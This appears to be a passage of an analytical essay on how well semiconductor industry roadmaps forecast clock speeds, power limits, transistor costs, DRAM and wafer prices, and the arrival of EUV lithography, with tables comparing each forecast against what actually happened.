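Between two clock ticks, a signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates. The time between ticks is therefore the number of gates multiplied by the time each one takes. Designers measure the chain in standard steps, each the time a simple gate needs to switch four copies of itself.

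Before 2001, clock speed doubled with each generation of manufacturing. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the chapter that modelled the main types of chip, attributes this to two roughly equal causes. Transistors became about 1.4 times faster, and designers cut the work into smaller stages, so that each clock tick covered fewer steps, which gave another factor of 1.4. A tick lasted 32 steps in the 180 nm generation and 26 in the 130 nm generation.

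The chapter gives three reasons why the chain could not keep getting shorter:

- A circuit cannot produce a clean clock pulse shorter than 6–8 steps.
- Each extra stage needs a storage element to hold its result, which uses up 1–3 steps of every tick.
- Some basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading the nearest cache, need about 14–16 steps.

The committee therefore fixed the chain at 16 steps from the 90 nm generation onwards. After that, clock speeds would rise only as fast as transistor speeds, which had historically risen about 17% a year.

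The numbers in the table follow from this. One step is about 14 times the basic switching delay of a transistor, which the 2001 edition put at 1.63 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in 2001 and 0.16 in 2016:

- 2001: 1.63 × 14 × 26 ≈ 593 picoseconds per tick, or 1.69 GHz
- 2016: 0.16 × 14 × 16 ≈ 36 picoseconds per tick, or 28 GHz

In the forecast, shorter chains account for a factor of only 1.6 and faster transistors for a factor of about 10. So the committee was right that chains would stop shrinking, but this hardly affected the result. Almost all of the growth came from assuming that transistors would keep getting faster at their historical pace and that chips could use all of the extra speed.

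### Dennard scaling

Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small amount of electrical capacitance, and the energy ends up as heat. The power a chip uses for switching is

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of the circuits that switch in a given tick, and frequency is the clock speed.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. If every dimension and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their previous values, each transistor switches about 1.4 times faster and uses about half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. While it held, each generation of chips had more transistors and a faster clock without running hotter.

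Without the fall in voltage, the result is very different. The table gives the change over one generation, first with Dennard scaling and then with a constant voltage:

| | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage constant, clock rises | Voltage constant, clock constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
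| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per mm² | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Power per mm² | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

A processor that uses 100 W at 130 nm and keeps the same area would still use 100 W five generations later, at 22 nm, if Dennard scaling held. With a constant voltage and a rising clock speed, it would use about 3,500 W in an area of a few square centimetres. If the clock speed also stayed constant, it would use about 600 W unless designers left more of the circuits idle.

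Clock speeds stopped rising so suddenly because, at a constant voltage, chips used their whole power budget even without an increase in clock speed. Even a smaller annual increase would have exceeded that budget.

The industry had been departing from Dennard's recipe for years before 2001. According to the 2001 chapter, voltage had been falling only to 0.85 of its previous value with each generation, and clock speeds had doubled, whereas ideal scaling would have multiplied them by 1.4. By the formula above, power per square millimetre was already doubling with each generation. This did not matter for a long time because early processors used so little power. By 1999 the increase was noticeable enough that Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart comparing the power density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor and the surface of the sun.

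### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and it switches faster the further the supply voltage is above that threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold therefore makes the transistor slower. But lowering the threshold increases leakage, the current that flows even when the transistor is off because some electrons always have enough heat energy to get across. Leakage grows roughly tenfold for each 0.06–0.1 V taken off the threshold. If both voltages keep falling, the power lost to leakage eventually outweighs the power saved on switching.

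The 2001 tables show how much the plan depended on ignoring leakage. The committee projected that the supply voltage would fall from 1.2 V in 2001 to 0.4 V in 2016, and the threshold voltage of fast transistors from 0.19 V to 0.003 V. Leakage current for a given transistor width would rise a thousandfold. In 2001 a transistor that was off carried about 1/90,000 of the current it carried when on, but in 2016 it would have carried about 1/150, and a chip would have had billions of transistors.

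Supply voltage levelled off at about 1 V instead of falling to the forecast 0.4 V. The forecast was too optimistic by about 6% a year (an error factor of 0.4), a smaller error than the clock forecast's. But power depends on the square of the voltage, so a circuit at 1 V uses just over six times as much power as the same circuit at 0.4 V and the same clock speed.

### Three revisions

The committee changed its clock forecast several times, and the first large change was in the wrong direction. The 2005 ITRS tables list 39.7 GHz for 2016 and 73 GHz for 2020. The ITRS *Executive Summary* (2007) then cut the 2016 figure to 9.2 GHz.

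| Forecast (GHz) | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| Error factor for 2016 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Annualised error | 14% | 23% | 10% |

The 2005 increase again came from the logic chain. According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005), new work on circuits suggested that designers could reduce the chain to 10–12 steps per tick, so the committee lowered its floor from 16 steps to 12. That alone raises the clock speed by a third, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

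This revision is hard to defend. Intel had cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because, according to Markov, its power density called for awkward cooling. The 2005 edition also doubled the expected supply voltage for 2016, from 0.4 V to 0.8 V. Together, the higher voltage and faster clock would make the same circuits use about 5.5 times as much power as in the 2001 plan. Yet the same edition paired this impossible clock speed with the right power limit, 198 W for a server processor in every year from 2008 to 2020.

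In 2007 the committee finally used its power limit to restrict the clock forecast. According to a footnote to the clock table, transistors should still improve by 17% a year, but clocks would rise by only about 8%, to reflect the recent slowdown and keep chips within 200 W. The 198 W limit itself was not new. According to the same footnote, the committee's 2005 forecast had simply raised the clock at the same rate as the fastest transistors.

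Kahng gives an insider's account of the revisions in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, a 2013 review of his group's work. He says the market set the limit of 130 W per chip. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) puts the limit at about 120 W and attributes it to reliability and the cost of packaging and cooling. The limit was therefore partly economic, since a manufacturer could have cooled a hotter chip, but few buyers of ordinary computers would have paid for it.

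Even 8% annual growth in clock speed would have increased power use, so Kahng's group assumed that designers would cut the share of circuits switching at any moment by 5% every year. Kahng calls this reduction "magic, design-based". It worked like the layout factor that the same group later added to its density model.

Slower clocks also let the committee lower its target for yearly transistor improvement from 17% to 13%. Between 2009 and 2011, specialists found that transistors improving by even 13% a year would leak too much current. Kahng therefore thought that from 2013 clock speeds would probably rise 4% a year, and transistors would improve by up to 8%.

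This last number has held up well. The top speed of Intel's fastest mainstream desktop processor rose from 3.9 GHz in 2013 to 5.8 GHz in 2022, or about 4.5% a year, though the chips could reach those speeds only in short bursts on a core or two. But speeds barely grew between 2004 and 2013, so a forecast of zero growth would have been the best available for those nine years and too low for the next nine.

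### Was the failure foreseeable?

The physics of leakage was known before the 2001 forecast. Dennard's 1974 paper, which gave the industry its recipe for shrinking transistors, also says that "subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired", referring to the current that leaks through a transistor that is nominally off. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They considered this leakage and the leakage through the thin insulator under the gate, and concluded that neither would cause serious trouble before 2004, the year Intel cancelled its 4 GHz chip.

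Engineers also learned about the problem as students. Jan Rabaey's textbook on digital circuits warned in its 1995 and 2003 editions that power was becoming the dominant concern and that no new technology seemed to be coming to relieve it.

The 2001 committee also knew about the power problem. In the System Drivers chapter, it projected that by the end of the roadmap, processors built with existing techniques would produce heat exceeding what their packages could remove by more than 20 times. Kahng recalled in 2013 that another chapter of the same edition had predicted that only 2–6% of a chip's logic could be switched on at once by around 2012, an effect researchers later named dark silicon.

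But none of this appeared in the explanation of why clocks would slow down. The three reasons listed in 2001 all concern the logic chain. By 2005 there were four, including one about heat, but only that affordable cooling discourages very short chains. The committee did not list the chip's total power as a limit on clock speed until 2007. By 2005 it had also cut its estimate of the excess power from more than 20 times to nearly 4 times, despite the faster clocks. One likely reason is that it now expected packages to cope with 200 W per square centimetre, up from 50 in 2001.

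A writer on an online forum later compared the editions and was puzzled that power appeared in them so late. The writer asked industry insiders whether the earlier committees had failed to see the breakdown coming, or had set ambitious targets and only later admitted defeat. Most replies explained the technical causes. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to say whether the numbers were wishful thinking. He added that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

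His answer has merit. Forecasters in the 1990s knew of two leaks, and engineers fixed one of them by replacing the gate insulator, which took about a decade. Someone who predicted in 1995 that both leaks would end progress would have been wrong about one.

However, a different material might have solved the insulator problem, while the leak below the threshold comes from the heat energy of the electrons, so no choice of material can remove it from an ordinary transistor. A forecaster could have recognized this difference in 2001. It was harder to judge how much heat buyers would accept from a chip, though the committee had a figure for that by 2005.

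One of Kahng's slides plots a slower scenario from the roadmap's 2000 update, labelled "w/o Innovation", in which clock speed doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 0.6 GHz in 1999, this gives about 6 GHz in 2016, an error factor of 1.5. The scenario deserves little credit for coming close, because it gives only about 1.4 GHz for 2004, when the real figure was 3.8 GHz. Its growth was too slow at first and too fast later, so the errors partly cancelled out.

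### The defence that these were targets

The 28.8 GHz figure can be defended as a target rather than a prediction, and Kahng's account supports that reading. He writes that clock speeds were already visibly flattening when his group settled on 8% annual growth in 2007. The group rejected a no-growth model because members felt it would stall work on transistors and circuits that other products needed. The 8% was therefore a number the group wanted the industry to believe in, but someone outside the industry who copied it into a forecast of computing power could not have known this from the table.

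The clock target also did some harm. According to the 2001 chapter, readers had turned past clock trends into requirements for transistor speed, and these requirements led to leaky transistors and extremely thin insulators. The target therefore pushed transistor designers towards the leakage that made it unreachable. That pressure eased only when the committee lowered the target in 2007.

Starting from a power limit did not guarantee a good forecast either. The 2001 edition includes a separate model of a chip for handheld devices, with a power budget of 0.1 W, and forecasts a clock speed of 1.2 GHz in 2016. Apple's main phone processor of that year ran at about 2.3 GHz, nearly twice the forecast. A power limit was the right kind of constraint, but 0.1 W was too low. Phones had larger batteries than the handheld organisers of 2001, and by 2013 Kahng's group was allowing about 2 W.

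### More cores, then parallel chips

Designers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip and running each more slowly. In the 2001 chapter's ideal case, two cores at half the clock speed and half the voltage do the same work as one core and, by the power formula, use a quarter of the power (2 × ½ × (½)² = ¼). Voltages could not fall nearly that far, but two cores at 80% of the clock speed and 80% of the voltage use about the same power as the original core (2 × 0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 1.02) and can do 1.6 times as much work.

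Making a single core more elaborate was a much worse use of transistors than adding cores. Pollack had observed that, on the same manufacturing process, a new core design took up two to three times the area of the old one but ran only about 1.5 times as fast. Two copies of the old core could in principle do twice the work in the same time.

The 2001 committee forecast the growth in core counts well. It expected chips to have several cores from the 130 nm generation, and the number to double with each generation, a 32-fold increase by 22 nm. Intel's largest server processor had one core in 2001 and 24 in 2016. Its typical desktop processors still had only four, because most desktop programs could not split their work among many cores. By 2011 the committee had lowered its forecast to 1.4 times as many cores per generation, citing the "power wall" and the difficulty of finding work that could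 run in parallel.

In its 2011 model of chips for network equipment, growth now comes mainly from more cores. Clock speeds rise by 5% a year and the number of cores by 40%, so after 15 years the clock is about twice as fast and there are about 155 times as many cores.

Graphics processors (GPUs) went much further in this direction. Drawing an image requires repeating the same calculation for millions of points, so a GPU can use thousands of small arithmetic units at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of many identical multiplications and additions, which is why AI developers adopted these chips.

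Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2001, a Pentium 4, ran at 2 GHz and could perform at most four operations per tick on 32-bit numbers, or 8 billion FLOP/s. The P100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2016, ran at only about 1.5 GHz, but its 3,584 arithmetic units could each do a multiplication and an addition per tick, which makes 10.6 trillion FLOP/s. That is 1,300 times as much, or growth of about 61% a year over the same 15 years as the roadmap.

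The comparison favors the GPU, which was a much larger and more expensive chip and was useful only for work that splits into many identical parts. The 2001 forecast implied that clock speeds would grow 17-fold by 2016, and they fell short of it by a factor of seven. Even so, anyone who had used that 17-fold growth to predict how much arithmetic a chip could do would have been far too pessimistic about the chips that mattered for AI.

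The power limit also rose once there were buyers willing to pay for cooling. The 2007 tables held server processors at 198 W from 2008 to 2022. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, the H100, draws up to 700 W.

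## Cost per transistor: the forecast of a steady fall

Once clock speeds levelled off, chips could do more work mainly by using more transistors, so progress depended on transistors getting cheaper. The roadmaps forecast this too. The 1994 table in Spencer and Seidel gives the cost of a transistor in a mass-produced processor and of one bit of DRAM, in thousandths of a cent:

| | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
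|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor transistor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| DRAM bit | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

In this table, the cost of a billion processor transistors falls from $10,000 in 1995 to $200 in 2010, a factor of 50, or 23% a year. The cost of a memory bit falls by a factor of 85 over the same period, or 26% a year.

### Why transistors became cheaper

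Flamm splits the cost of a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

Each new generation roughly halves the area per transistor. It also needs more steps and more expensive machines, which should raise the cost per square centimetre of good silicon, the part of the wafer that ends up in working chips. But manufacturers moved from time to time to larger wafers, which cost less to process per square centimetre.

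Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, cites an estimate that processing cost per area of wafer rose by 5.5% a year from 1983 to 1998. Factories were also scrapping fewer chips, so he treats the cost of good silicon as roughly constant. The cost of a transistor then falls exactly as fast as its area:

- With a new generation every three years, cost falls to (½)^(1/3) ≈ 0.79 of its value each year, a fall of 21%.
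- With a new generation every two years, it falls to (½)^(1/2) ≈ 0.71, a fall of almost 30%.

The 1994 forecast of 23% a year is close to the three-year rate, as it should be, since the table has three years between generations. But its rows don't quite fit together. Density rises 22.5-fold and cost falls 50-fold, so the cost of a square centimetre of logic has to fall from $40 to $18 while the features on it become five times finer. The 1992 workshop had been more cautious and expected wafer processing to get only slightly cheaper, from $4.00 per square centimetre in 1992 to $3.50 in 2007. (The $40 presumably also covers scrapped chips, testing and packaging.)

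The 1992 figures were budgets, and the working groups had to find technology that fit them. The workshop gave lithography 35% of the total and wiring and etching 25%. Spencer and Seidel say that no earlier industry roadmap had made production cost a key measure.

### Intel's two accounts of its costs

Chip makers rarely publish their costs. In 2015 Intel showed its shareholders a chart of the two parts of Flamm's formula, with every value set to 1 for its 130 nm process. Flamm read the numbers off the chart:

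| | 2002 (130 nm) | 2006 (65 nm) | 2010 (32 nm) | 2014 (14 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing cost per area | 1 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 2.49 |
| Area per transistor | 1 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Cost per transistor | 1 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Cost per transistor fell by about 17% a year. It would have fallen by almost 30% a year if each new Intel generation, introduced every two years, had halved the area per transistor at the same processing cost per area. But the area shrank by only 38% in most generations because processor wiring was getting more complicated. Processing cost per area also rose 2.5-fold, partly because the 450 mm wafers that Intel had expected for its 22 nm generation never arrived.

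Flamm doubts that the 2015 chart shows measured costs. The area per transistor shrinks by the same 38% in each of five successive generations, which looks more like a trend line than factory data. The chart also contradicts one that Intel showed shareholders in 2012. In the 2012 chart, the cost of a transistor fell by 89% between the 90 nm process of 2004 and the 22 nm process of 2012, but in the 2015 chart it fell by only 74%. Relative to the 90 nm transistor, the 22 nm transistor is therefore 2.3 times as expensive in the 2015 chart as in the 2012 chart.

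Flamm thinks a change of definition is an important reason why Intel's 2012 and 2015 charts differ. Intel apparently stopped counting the transistors on real chips and began to use the density that its layout rules allowed in theory. The change also reversed the trend in how fast costs fell. In the 2012 chart, the decline slows from about 30% a year until 2007 to 18% afterwards, while in the 2015 chart it speeds up from 12–18% a year to 19% at 14 nm.

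The 1994 forecast was fairly accurate by either account. On the 2012 chart, cost per transistor fell 89-fold from Intel's 350 nm process of 1995, where the 1994 table also starts, to its 32 nm process of early 2010. The forecast fall was 50-fold. With Intel's 2015 figures for the years after 2004, the actual fall is 44-fold. The error factor is therefore 1.8 (too pessimistic) or 0.9 (slightly too optimistic), which is at most 3.9% a year over the 15 years. These error factors cover the fall since 1995, not the cost in cents.

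The DRAM forecast was also good. It was 0.0002 thousandths of a cent per bit for 2010, or about $2 for a one-gigabit chip, and buyers paid roughly $1–3 that year.

The same group had underestimated logic density for 2010 by a factor of three. Its cost forecast was more accurate because the group also wrongly expected silicon to get cheaper, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

Intel's 2015 presentation also forecast that its 10 nm process would cut the cost of a transistor by 41%. Flamm takes the expected date to be late 2017, which makes the fall 21% a year. Intel shipped the first of these processors in late 2019, and a 41% fall over five years is only 9.7% a year. Even if Intel was exactly right about the saving, it overstated the yearly rate by a factor of about two.

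### Prices stopped falling around 2011

Economists who lack cost data use prices, and they adjust them so that an index compares chips of equal capability. Flamm's two studies give these yearly changes:

| | DRAM | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | −40% | −38% |
| 1985–1994 | −20% | −27% |
| 1995–1999 | −46% | −50% |
| 2005–2011 (processors from 2007) | −38% | −11% |
| 2011–2016 (processors to 2015) | +2% | −3% |

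The rows come from several indexes, so small differences between rows mean little. Until the 2000s, prices mostly fell faster than the 21–30% that smaller features alone would explain, because designers also found tighter layouts and chips became faster. The fall in the price of wafers made to order for other companies also slowed, from 16% in 2005 to 8% in 2010, after adjustment for quality.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, however, found that Intel's processor prices fell by 42% a year in 2009–2013, as fast as in 2000–2004. They used only prices from a chip's first year on sale and adjusted for quality with a single measure, its score on standard test programs. Flamm replies that Sawyer and So repeated the analysis with more features of each chip, such as its number of cores, and found that prices fell much more slowly. His reply is convincing on the method, but it doesn't solve the problem that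 large computer makers often didn't pay Intel's list prices.

Costs can keep falling after prices stop. Around 2010, when its rival AMD was weak, Intel began pushing hard to raise its profit margins. Its costs could therefore have fallen by 17% a year while its customers saw almost none of the savings.

### Did the fall stop at 28 nm?

Many companies design chips but pay a foundry (a contract manufacturer such as TSMC) to make them. From about 2012, several of these companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, complained publicly that their transistors were no longer getting much cheaper. Nvidia and AMD therefore skipped the 20 nm generation for graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm for five years, until 2016. A marketing director at Samsung's foundry business said that the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm.

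Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops stacked chips and so has an interest in the answer, argued in 2014 that 28 nm was the last generation to make transistors cheaper. He found support in a course that Google's Milind Shah gave at a chip conference in 2023. Shah compared the cost of 100 million logic gates across generations and concluded that the usual reduction had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports that his cost figures for 5 nm and 3 nm are slightly higher than for 28 nm.

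If Shah is right, the old trend quickly became useless as a forecast. TSMC began mass production at 28 nm in about 2012. Anyone who extended the historical fall of 21–30% a year from then until 2023 would have expected transistors to be 13 to 45 times cheaper than they actually were that year.

But the evidence behind the earlier claims was thin. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said in a 2015 talk that all the graphs of rising costs went back to one report by the consultancy IBS, according to a summary on the blog of Cadence, a chip-design software company. IBS had used a model, and the foundries publish little that could confirm or refute it. Google pays foundries to make its own chips, so Shah probably had better information than whoever drew those graphs. His conclusion also fits the behaviour of Nvidia and AMD, which had money at stake.

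Much of the disagreement comes from counting different costs. Intel's charts cover manufacturing only. Flamm thinks the gloomier charts probably also include the cost of designing a chip and making its masks, the patterned plates through which lithography machines print the circuits. A company pays these costs once per design, however many chips it sells:

- A set of masks cost $450,000–700,000 at 130 nm and $10–18 million at 14 nm.
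- Designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million at 90 nm, $170 million at 32/28 nm and $270 million at 16/14 nm.

Suppose a company moves a chip from 28 nm to 14 nm. Flamm's wafer estimates and Intel's 2015 chart imply that a 32 nm wafer cost about $5,300 to process, and that the same number of transistors cost about $2,400 at 14 nm. If the foundry had Intel's costs and passed on the whole saving, the company would save $2,900 on each old wafer it replaced. But the new design costs $100 million more, so the company would have to replace about 35,000 old wafers, or some 20 million fingernail-sized chips (100 mm²), to break even. The cost of masks raises this number further.

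Intel sold perhaps 300–400 million processors in 2014 and could spread its fixed costs over all of them, so its falling costs and the complaints of smaller buyers can both be real. Fixed costs explain less about Nvidia or Google, which order in large volumes. The foundry's price, which includes its profit, matters more for them.

A forecast of how much computing a dollar will buy depends on buyers' cost per transistor, which, according to the best available evidence, has been flat since 28 nm. Gains in the price-performance of AI chips since then must have come mostly from other sources, such as better chip design.

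### Wafer prices at the newest processes

TSMC doesn't publish its prices, and press reports disagree. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, has collected two versions. In one, a 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer 50% more. In the other, 3 nm wafers cost $25,000–27,000 and 2 nm wafers about $30,000. TSMC's density gain between the two generations is about 15% for a typical chip, so the change in cost per transistor is the price ratio divided by 1.15:

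| 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Price ratio | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | 1.50 | +30% |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | 1.20 | +4% |
| $27,000 | $30,000 | 1.11 | −3% |

Transistors become clearly more expensive in the first version and stay about the same in the second. The next process, A16, may be worse. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer. At that price, A16 would have to be 50% denser than 2 nm to keep the cost of a transistor constant.

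Prices for existing processes are rising too. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported an expected 15% increase for 3 nm in the second half of 2026. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) reported that TSMC also plans to charge 10% more in 2027, including for older processes. If it does, a company that keeps an old design on an old process will pay more for the same transistors, a possibility the 1994 table did not include.

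It is unclear how much of this reflects manufacturing cost. TSMC could make 160,000–175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. It also has little competition at these processes, so it can raise prices even if its costs don't change. A new competitor could bring prices down. *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus plans to sell 2 nm-class wafers for about $20,000 in 2027. If they are as dense as TSMC's, their transistors would cost 13–36% less than TSMC's 3 nm ones did before the latest increases. But Rapidus has yet to show that it can make these wafers in volume.

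### The memory shortage of 2026

DRAM prices moved much further in 2026, for reasons that have little to do with memory cell size. Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers every quarter. At the start of the year, TrendForce expected conventional DRAM (the kind in ordinary computers and servers) to cost 55–60% more in the first quarter than in the previous one. On 2 February, TrendForce (2026) raised this forecast to 90–95%. It forecast a further 58–63% rise for the second quarter. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives later figures of about 80% for the second quarter and 40% for the third. Estimates for the fourth quarter range from 10–15%, in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), to about 20%.

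The 40% may be too high as an average. According to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), the industry's DRAM revenue grew by 24.5% in the third quarter, so unless manufacturers shipped less memory, the average price rose by no more than that. If the third-quarter rise was between 20% and 40%, DRAM will cost about four to six times as much at the end of 2026 as at the end of 2025.

The 1994 table's rate implied a 26% fall in price that year. A forecast using that rate would have been wrong by a factor of five to eight after one year, while the clock speed forecast took 15 years to be wrong by a factor of seven. Even a forecast of constant prices, based on the fact that DRAM prices stopped falling after 2011, would have been wrong by a factor of four to six. Specialists who follow this market every week had to raise their forecast for a single quarter by about a third of the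 original price during that quarter.

AI data centres caused most of the increase. Cloud companies were more willing than other customers to accept higher prices, and memory makers gave priority to modules for AI servers. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grew by 50%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go to everything other than memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 would go to those other things, and it would buy less of them than the $53 did unless their prices fell.

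That estimate is probably too high now. In November TrendForce lowered its forecasts of 2027 memory revenue, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026), and it expects flash prices to fall from the second quarter. Forecasters disagree about whether DRAM supply is growing. TrendForce expected shipments to increase in the fourth quarter of 2026, while industry sources in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters.

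TrendForce forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If TrendForce's forecasts are right, DRAM will cost four to eight times as much at the end of 2027 as at the end of 2025. The price would then have to fall by 38–49% a year for three years to return to its 2025 level by the end of 2030. DRAM prices have fallen even faster before, by 64% a year between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, after a boom in demand for personal computers.

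## New factory equipment: EUV lithography and 450 mm wafers

The forecasts of density and cost assumed that chip makers would get new equipment on time, and the roadmaps gave dates for that equipment. Two of these dates were badly wrong. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a much shorter wavelength, entered production in 2019, nine years after the 2001 committee thought the industry would need a successor to ordinary light. Wafers 450 mm across, which Intel and others expected to make silicon cheaper to process, never came into use. Density rose anyway because chip makers found another way to print fine lines, but they found no replacement for the larger wafer.

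### Why the roadmaps wanted EUV

To print one layer of a chip, a lithography machine shines light through that layer's mask. A lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and projects it onto a wafer coated with resist, a material that changes chemically where light hits it. The machine prints one rectangle at a time until it has covered the wafer. A developer then washes away part of the resist, and etching cuts the remaining pattern into the material below.

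Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, which limits how fine the pattern can be. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2005) gives the smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the quality of the resist, and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

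In 2001 the industry was moving to 193 nm light and planned to go on to 157 nm. With an aperture of 0.9 and a k₁ of 0.3, both demanding values at the time, the formula gives a half-pitch of 64 nm at 193 nm and 52 nm at 157 nm. This fits the ITRS's *Lithography* (2001), which judged that a half-pitch of 45 nm, due in 2010, was beyond optical lithography. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even a machine with an aperture of 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.4 can print a half-pitch of 16 nm.

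The group listed EUV as a candidate from 2007, and as one of the methods that could take over in 2010. Later groups moved the date in the ITRS's *Lithography* (2003), the ITRS's *Lithography* (2009), the ITRS's *Lithography* (2011) and the ITRS's *Lithography* (2015). The table compares the forecast wait, counted to the year in the third column, with the actual wait until 2019:

| Edition | Earliest year for EUV | Year it was likely or necessary | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Actual / forecast |
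|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2007 | 2010 | 9 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2010 | 2013 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 2005 | 2010 | 2013 | 8 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 2009 | 2013 | 2016 | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2011 | – | 2013 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 2015 | 2018 | 2018 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |

The wait was usually 1.3 to 2 times as long as forecast. The 2011 group's forecast was much further off. They wrote that a non-optical method had to enter production in 2013, when flash memory would reach a half-pitch of 22 nm. A year later, Neisser and Wurm reported in *ITRS lithography roadmap* (2012) that the industry still hadn't decided how to print that half-pitch.

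According to the lithographer Anthony Yen, EUV research began in the mid-1980s and high-volume production began in 2019, at the 7 nm generation of logic chips (*EUV lithography*). The forecast for the next type of EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.55, was similarly optimistic. In 2015 the roadmap group expected the first one in 2020 at the earliest, but Yen says these machines became available in 2024. The wait was nine years, 1.8 times the forecast minimum of five.

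### A light source that was too weak

Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so ten reflections leave about 3% of it (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

EUV light is also hard to make. *Why EUV Is So Difficult*, a late 2016 article in Semiconductor Engineering, describes a generator that releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, each 25 micrometres across. A laser hits every droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Sources at the time used a 20-kilowatt laser to produce 80–125 watts of EUV light. A weaker source means longer exposures and fewer wafers per hour, which spreads the machine's price over fewer wafers.

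The roadmap groups knew this early. They listed the light source among the main challenges in 2003, and in 2009 they asked for more than 180 watts. When the 2013 edition came out, sources were still good for little more than testing the machines. Progress after that was quick:

| | Source power | Output | Time available for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached in 2015 | – | several hundred wafers a day | 55–60% |
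| Reached in 2016 | 80 W | 60 wafers an hour | 70–80% |
| Upgrade under way in late 2016 | 125 W | 85 wafers an hour | – |
| Wanted for production | 250 W | 125 wafers an hour | 90% or more |

With the resists chip makers had, analysts expected a 125-watt machine to print only 70 wafers an hour, or about 840 a day allowing for interruptions. A machine that met all the requirements in the last row could print up to 2,700 a day (125 × 24 × 0.9).

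The required source power had risen from 180 to 250 watts while the industry waited for EUV. Smaller features receive fewer photons, so random variation in the number of photons does more damage to the pattern, and more light is needed to compensate. SPIE's *The road to extreme-ultraviolet lithography* warned that production at a half-pitch of 32 nm would probably need more power than the targets of the time, and that 22 nm would need more still. With each year of delay, EUV would have to print finer features when it arrived, which required a stronger source. The 2015 ITRS group noted that a technology could improve and still fall further behind its targets, since the targets had become harder in the previous two years. This probably explains some of the slippage. The IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) forecasts that the necessary dose of light will rise by about a third with each generation of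 logic chips until 2031.

### Several exposures per layer

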